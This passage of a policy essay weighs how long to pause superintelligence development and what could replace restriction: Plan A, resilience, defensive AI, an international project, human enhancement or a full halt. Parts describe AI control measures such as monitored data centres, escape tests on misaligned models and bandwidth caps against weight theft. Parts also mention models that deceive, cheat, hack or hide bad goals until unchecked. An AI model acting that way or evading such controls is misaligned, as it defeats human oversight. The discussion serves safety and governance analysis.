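Most of the delays are shorter than ten years, because waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and the work is soon done when it is very fast. In a more elaborate version, safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an argument against restricting development now and for a short delay later.

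In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this position abhorrent. But Bostrom himself wrote, in a comment on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he would not endorse the existing-people view all things considered. In the forum version of the paper, he explains that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it out because of the paper's length.

Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when their existence is at stake. He also thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about the same rate. The lower rate is better for a short delay, but over several decades it would rise as the people now alive grew older.

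Carlsmith estimates the existential risk to civilisation as a whole from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. The next table shows the results of Bostrom's formula for each rate, assuming that the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The last row also assumes that a successful superintelligence would eliminate all other existential risks.

| What waiting costs each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
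|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of living people die (Bostrom) | 8 months | 19% |
| 0.75% of living people die (Carlsmith) | 11 years | 6% |
| 0.1% chance of another existential catastrophe (Carlsmith) | 29 years | 0.9% |

The best delay therefore depends greatly on whose interests count and how fast people are dying. Few people would expect safety research to keep up a steady pace for 29 years, so that figure is probably too long. Carlsmith concludes that delay is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk of losing control by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be quite easy for some years, though maybe not for decades. He also criticises advocates who would keep a ban until somebody had a formal proof of safety, because other dangers accumulate in the meantime.

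### From an ideal pause to a real one

These calculations assume that a pause works perfectly and ends when it should. Under those conditions, Carlsmith expects a wise and well-coordinated world would wait several years before building superintelligence, but he is much less sure about the real world.

His main doubt is whether anyone can restrain research in a rival country. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth catches up in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow these efficiency gains, but automated research could speed them up. So he thinks a pause of a few years is feasible but doubts that one could last for decades.

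He is more hopeful about political will, which may change as AI begins to transform people's lives. He borrows Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. He also expects strict national laws to be easier to achieve than an international agreement.

Carlsmith wants governments to be able to slow AI down if the evidence calls for it, which he calls "building the brakes". But he thinks people worried about AI should not give up technical safety research to campaign only for a ban. He thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He doesn't think people will have that choice anyway, because someone will get around any real restriction, and somebody will eventually need to know how to make AI safe.

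### Which mistake is easier to undo?

Supporters of restriction argue that delay is the safer mistake, because a government can lift an unnecessary ban but nobody can undo human extinction. This is a strong argument for a short delay but a weaker one for an open-ended ban, since deaths during the wait are also irreversible and governments may never lift the ban. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance society would impose an indefinite ban in practice.

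Bostrom thinks this danger is greatest under a tightly enforced international prohibition, because AI development could not continue anywhere. He adds that officials might keep putting off the end of a pause even if they intend to lift it.

Opponents argue that controls are hard to remove once they exist. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom quotes a 2013 warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that a surveillance system built for lawful use would be "difficult to dismantle" and too powerful in the wrong hands. Kapoor and Narayanan give evidence on both sides. Terrorists' use of dynamite led to a lasting increase in FBI surveillance, but the American government eventually dropped its controls on encryption.

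The opponents' claim is more plausible for monitoring people than for controlling chips. Governments have removed AI controls easily so far. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and soon reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Those rules cost large companies money, which gave the companies good reason to lobby against them. People under surveillance are usually less organised, and the agency that watches them has an interest in keeping its powers.

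Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, under which a restriction ends unless governments renew it. Officials would have to justify the restriction again every few years, so a ban would be less likely to stay in force through neglect, and a surveillance agency would be less likely to become permanent. But with a fixed end date, companies would also know when to have their chips ready.

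## What could replace restriction in the long run?

A temporary restriction is useful only if something else protects people by the time it ends. That could be a superintelligence people can trust, a society that can withstand AI-assisted attacks, or an international body that owns the technology. Some of these would take months to prepare and others about forty years. People disagree about how long a delay has to last.

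### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei argues for an extra year or two because today's models are worth studying. He writes that trying to fix the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now observe the failures they want to prevent.

Lifland replies that nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. His colleague Kokotajlo gave several reasons in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A capable model with bad goals might realise this and hide them until it no longer needs to, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Kokotajlo expects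 this to take more than a year, and he thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only people did the research.

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about the goal, since Amodei speaks of greatly reducing the risk and Lifland wants high confidence. The rest of their disagreement is about how fast safety research can go. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% and research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Getting it down to 1% takes 1.9 years if research removes 80% a year, 4.3 years if it removes half, and 28 years if it removes a tenth. If the risk starts at 60%, the first two figures each rise by less than two years. The speed of research therefore matters more than the initial risk, and nobody has a good estimate of that speed.

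Even Amodei's year or two is longer than the delay his own proposals would gain. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day period by 37 days. If longer waits keep adding delay at the same rate, a wait of about six months would gain one year, and a wait of about a year would gain two. The law Amodei proposes would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, so it could in principle gain a year or two.

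### A slow climb to superintelligence

Plan A uses the delay to learn how to build superintelligence safely. In its scenario, the deal postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. During the pause in the mid-2030s, the United States and China use their expert-level AIs to work on alignment.

The plan does not assume that these AIs are trustworthy. Astral Codex Ten explains that the AIs would work in guarded data centres while AIs from other companies and countries monitored them. People would search visitors for USB drives, and researchers would deliberately create some misaligned models to test whether they could escape. Connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades.

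That last safeguard is hard to combine with selling AI. Making a leak of one terabyte, roughly the size of the largest public models, take twenty years would require capping the connection at 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 400 tokens, a second. That might be enough for a research site, but a company with millions of customers would need faster connections and a way to tell a customer's answer from a disguised piece of the model.

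If the safeguards hold, AIs could do an enormous amount of research. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, which would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in a single year. He finds it plausible that they could solve alignment in a few years if they are honest. People would therefore first need to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do the later work. In the best case, the AIs would design a new kind of AI whose behaviour people could prove things about.

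In Plan A, the AIs are ready when researchers are very certain they are aligned. In the story, this happens around 2040, and governments then give AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders still make policy. Superintelligence requires a higher standard of proof, and Scott Alexander would give the trusted AIs until 2100 if they asked. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

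Nate Soares of MIRI, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, says that people working on alignment with AIs would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be to give up on anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. This is a serious problem for Plan A, because officials would rely partly on AIs' advice to judge whether the AIs were safe. Having rival companies' AIs check the work helps, but those AIs might share the same faults if developers trained them in similar ways.

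Other critics worry more about the regulators. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one reader imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model subtly smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, some of them busy with environmental complaints about a data centre, and European and American companies copy the method before the regulator raises the matter with India. The commenter doubts that governments could slow research more than twofold in this way. A twofold slowdown would still be useful, but the plan needs regulators to notice dangerous methods as well as slow down ordinary ones.

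Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Preparing society for dangerous AI

Another approach is to let dangerous capabilities spread eventually and make them less harmful when they do. Bernardi and colleagues divide the possible measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it, and those that remedy the damage afterwards. If one measure fails, the others still help. For example, police could make it riskier to lock a hospital's computers for ransom, engineers could fix the software flaws that the crime depends on, and the hospital could keep offline backups so that it can continue treating patients.

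Toner wants governments to take such measures during the adaptation buffer, before a dangerous capability spreads. She sees two ways to lengthen the time for preparation. Companies and governments can delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new models private, and researchers can forecast it before it appears. The total is then

preparation time = warning before the capability appears + normal lag + added delay

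Defenders would have two and a half years if they got a year's warning, the normal lag was six months, and delaying open releases added another year. With only the normal lag, they would have six months.

Defenders can do little in a lag of six to seven months, as cybersecurity in 2026 shows. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted in July that the project's disclosure window was 90 days plus a further 45.

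Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the day a new closed model comes out, and a comparable open model follows six or seven months later. If the full 135-day disclosure window passes before users have a repair and know how urgent it is, they have 48 to 78 days to install it before the open model arrives. If the defender takes three months to find the flaw, attackers have the open model before the window closes. A published repair can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's test with Firefox showed. Delaying open releases by a year would give users much more time, but this would help only if hospitals and power companies used it to install updates faster.

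A good sign of readiness in cybersecurity would be that most important systems, including those run by small organisations, are patched well within the buffer. Governments could already measure how quickly these systems are patched.

Biological defences take longer. Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert, offers a sketch that includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Equipment might take a year or two to stockpile, but scientists have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades. A six-month buffer would be far too short, so governments have to start preparing based on a forecast. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create them.

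She acknowledges that the strategy could fail. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive at once. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more heavily on resilience. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies and institutions change slowly. That would give society time to adapt, with many separate protections instead of one central control. They would rather make AI widely available, so that defenders have it too and no company gains too much power.

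This conflicts with preparing for superintelligence. In a passage quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, they argue that open models would increase resilience but could unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence, while non-proliferation has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They think a compromise is unlikely to work. Their argument is convincing for open-weight models, which a company either publishes or keeps private. It is much less convincing for measures that are worth having on either view, such as backups, disease monitoring and faster software updates. They count transparency among such measures.

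Their approach depends on AI advancing gradually enough for institutions to keep up. Another reader, who doubts that superintelligence is near, said any of three things would change their mind: AI raising economic growth above 10% a year, AI raising unemployment above 20%, or a security threat far worse than any so far. More sceptics and supporters should commit to tests like these. But growth and unemployment depend on how widely businesses use AI, and a model inside a laboratory could become dangerous before it affected either.

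### Can advanced AI guard against dangerous AI?

Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Defenders already use AI to find software flaws, though Toner treats this as only one part of a wider effort. More capable systems might monitor other AIs, trace a new disease to its source or look for hidden data centres. At the extreme, a trustworthy superintelligence could stop anyone from building a dangerous one, making restrictions on ordinary developers unnecessary.

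Using a guard AI to defend against superintelligence would require building the kind of system that restriction was meant to postpone. The guard would have to be capable enough to stop a dangerous superintelligence, and a guard that capable would be catastrophic if it were unaligned. It would be ready only when people could safely let it act without approval, which is nearly the same as having solved alignment. A non-agentic system such as Scientist AI might avoid some of this danger, but it could only advise people or trigger other safeguards.

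*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the leading companies might attempt this if governments fail to agree on a pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would stop together just short of superintelligence for as long as their joint lead over the others lasted. They would use their very advanced models for alignment research, then release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned, just before a less careful company could release its own. Alexander calls this plan dangerous and recommends it only as a fallback.

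His examples of a joint lead are two months and six months. If Kokotajlo is right that alignment will take more than a year, neither is long enough. The plan also requires the companies to judge how close they are to superintelligence, because stopping too early wastes the lead and stopping too late could be fatal.

### One owner for the most powerful AI

Governments could also make one international project the only legal developer of advanced AI. The United States proposed something close to this for atomic energy in 1946. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a project for AI, called the Multinational AGI Consortium. Member states would ban advanced AI development outside it and share the benefits of its work.

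A joint project would remove the race among its members, so its scientists could take as long as they needed. Governments could perhaps set one up in a few years. It would be ready when members had closed their own frontier projects, moved the necessary chips to secure sites and agreed on how to make decisions. But it would not replace restriction, because the ban on everyone else would have to continue for as long as outsiders could build something dangerous. The project would also get harder to protect as training got cheaper.

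Making decisions may be the hardest part. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor the use of computing power but has no procedure for deciding what to allow, so it is only half a deal. The problem would be worse in a joint project. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, while members of a joint project would have to agree on every new model and eventually on what a superintelligence should value.

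Members might also use the project's discoveries in secret. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes restricting advanced research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials and researchers always present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another points out that if these researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and either could use it without the other's knowledge. Secrecy would keep the method from terrorists, but the agreement would survive only if both governments were too afraid of the technology to use it. Publishing everything, as Plan A proposes, makes the two governments more equal but also gives terrorists the method.

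### Could smarter people solve the problem?

Some supporters of a long halt want to use it to increase human intelligence. They hope more capable people would find a way to align superintelligence, or to live without it, that nobody can see today. A commenter in the same discussion considers this the best use of extra time, arguing that if alignment is as far beyond us as a Moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks, another decade of work by the same people won't help much.

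The proposal is to raise intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. About one person in 740 is now at least that far above average. If everybody gained 45 points, half the population would be at least that far above today's average. Changing the genes of embryos seems the most practical method, and one researcher in the discussion thinks it quite likely to work within a couple of decades. He now considers his earlier proposal to edit adults' genes much too optimistic, because getting the changes into the brain would take big breakthroughs. Other commenters suggest connecting brains to computers or copying a person's mind into one.

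Embryo editing would be slow even if the science went well. If doctors could do it safely 15 years from now and the first children began research at 25, that research would start in about 40 years. One of Plan A's authors thinks raising the whole population's intelligence that much would also take at least 40 years, and would still be very unlikely after 60. Many people also find the idea abhorrent, and governments would have to lift their bans on heritable gene editing.

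The same author doubts that smarter people would be safer. Many people at the leading AI companies are already highly intelligent, and an enhanced generation might simply build superintelligence faster. Supporters reply that most enhanced people would see the danger and restrain the rest, but nobody can test this in advance. Enhancement could replace a halt only once enhanced adults had made clear progress on alignment and showed no unusual wish to race. It would do nothing directly about terrorists, and it is realistic only if a halt can last two generations.

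### Would a long halt collapse?

The AI Futures Project calls a complete halt Plan S, for "Shut It All Down". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed version. Plan A takes a halt seriously, and one co-author says it might even be better than Plan A. Plan A recommends its own approach mainly because it expects a halt to break down before anyone has used the time well, which would restart the race.

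Astral Codex Ten gives two nuclear precedents. The START treaty and its successor, New START, covered American and Russian nuclear forces for most of the years from 1994 to 2026, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement, partly because of the war in Ukraine and partly because of American concern about China's growing arsenal. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left.

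These cases show that an agreement can fail because of an unrelated dispute. But the START treaties restrained two hostile powers for about three decades, which is as long as many supporters of Plan S want a halt to last, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer still. An AI halt would require a greater sacrifice from governments than these treaties, because it would mean giving up a technology of great commercial value.

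Friedman reports that Plan A estimates a 48% chance that even its own agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, that would be 6.3% a year. The table shows the chance that an agreement survives at this rate and at two lower ones.

| Yearly chance of failure | Survives 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 52% | 27% | 14% | 7% |
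| 3% | 74% | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 67% |

At the first rate, human enhancement would have only a 7% chance of being ready in time. But the rate probably wouldn't stay constant. An agreement might get stronger as governments came to rely on it, or weaker as training got cheaper and leaders forgot why their predecessors had signed. An agreement could also be seriously impaired without collapsing, and governments could repair some of the damage.

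Supporters of Plan S reply that governments can limit the harm of a collapse by dismantling the chip industry. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes destroying many existing AI chips, the factories that make them, the EUV machines in those factories and the equipment for building more EUV machines, and dispersing the engineers. The commenter expects that rebuilding the industry and training frontier AI again would then take 10 to 20 years. On that estimate, if the agreement collapsed after ten years, nobody could resume the race until year 20 or 30, and governments could use the gap to negotiate again.

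That estimate is a reasonable guess. Even China, which already makes chips, may need until the late 2030s to build commercial-scale EUV machines. Engineers who had built the machines before would probably work faster than the inventors did, especially if somebody had kept the designs. The losses also look larger than the commenter suggests, because the most advanced factories make processors for phones and ordinary computers as well as for AI.

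Hidden chips are another problem. One of Plan A's authors notes that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have vastly more. If the world had destroyed its large data centres, the same project might be the most powerful on Earth, and it could improve its methods for years while negotiations continued. The commenter replies that most chips fail after about five years and that a secret project could not replace them. The commenter also puts the chance that spies would find the project above 70%, and thinks other countries would then very likely bomb it. Even if that is right, the chance of missing it could be as high as 30%, which is a large risk when one success could be enough.

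Another commenter suggests a less drastic plan, in which governments would keep Plan A's inspections but tightly restrict the supply of chips, and accept that methods would keep improving slowly. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave less unused computing power than Plan A if the agreement failed, and would do less economic damage than destroying every factory.

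If the deal collapsed, Plan A would rely on mutually assured compute destruction to return computing power to roughly its level before the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that a country might trigger this destruction for other reasons. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by crippling both economies.

The choice between the plans also depends on whether waiting would make the world a safer place to build superintelligence. The commenter who wants to dismantle the chip industry hopes for a century of progress like the one that turned France and Germany from enemies in the 1920s into close partners. But that century included the Second World War, and an agreement lasting as long might have to survive a similar conflict. Supporters of Plan A would rather act while the governments that made the deal are still in power and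 understand it.

Governments do not have to choose immediately, because both plans begin with an agreement between the United States and China and an inventory of chips. Soares thinks Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt. Switching from a halt to Plan A is also possible, since the body that enforced the halt could later allow development up to a ceiling. Switching to a halt gets harder once businesses depend on AI workers, and switching to Plan A gets harder once the chip factories are gone.

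### What has to be ready before the restriction ends?

The table shows what each successor could protect against, and the work that would have to happen during the delay.

| Successor | Misuse by small groups | Uncontrolled superintelligence | Time needed | Work during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe superintelligence (Plan A) | Strong, if it can guard against misuse | Strong, if alignment succeeds | About a decade, possibly much longer | Secure data centres, verification tools, alignment research |
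| Social resilience | Good in cybersecurity, weaker in biology | Very weak | Months to many years | Faster updates, disease monitoring, stockpiles, recovery plans |
| Defensive AI | Good while defenders have better models | Only if the defender is aligned | Available now for software, unknown for superintelligence | Early access for defenders, tests of trustworthiness |
| Joint international project | Weak once training is cheap | Good while the ban on others holds | A few years to set up, then permanent enforcement | Voting rules, shared sites, closure of national projects |
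| Human enhancement | None | Indirect | About 40 years | Genetic research, long-term safety studies, public consent |

Resilience can replace restrictions meant to prevent misuse, one capability at a time. Once hospitals can install software patches quickly, for example, there is less reason to keep a hacking model private. But even a resilient society can't repair the damage after a superintelligence has taken control, so better defences against hackers don't justify lifting limits on frontier development. A government that set a single date for lifting both kinds of restriction would either restrict ordinary models too long or allow the release of the most dangerous ones too soon.

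It would be safer to lift each restriction only when its own test is passed. For an open-weight model, the test could be how quickly important organisations recover from a simulated attack. For superintelligence, it would have to be a safety argument that independent scientists, including some from rival countries, had tried hard and failed to refute. Officials would also need to decide beforehand what to do if the results kept falling short, since pressure to lower the standard would grow every year.

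Time alone would not make any of these successors ready. If companies spent a two-year delay improving their products while governments waited for it to end, both would then face the same dangers, but with cheaper chips and better methods available. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, notes that no other proposal has a published scenario nearly as detailed as Plan A's, which makes it hard to compare the proposals or find their hidden problems. He wants researchers to write competing scenarios.

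Verification tools are a good place to start, because Plan A, a full halt and a joint project would all need them. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo also wants engineers to develop kits that would let existing data centres run models but not train them.
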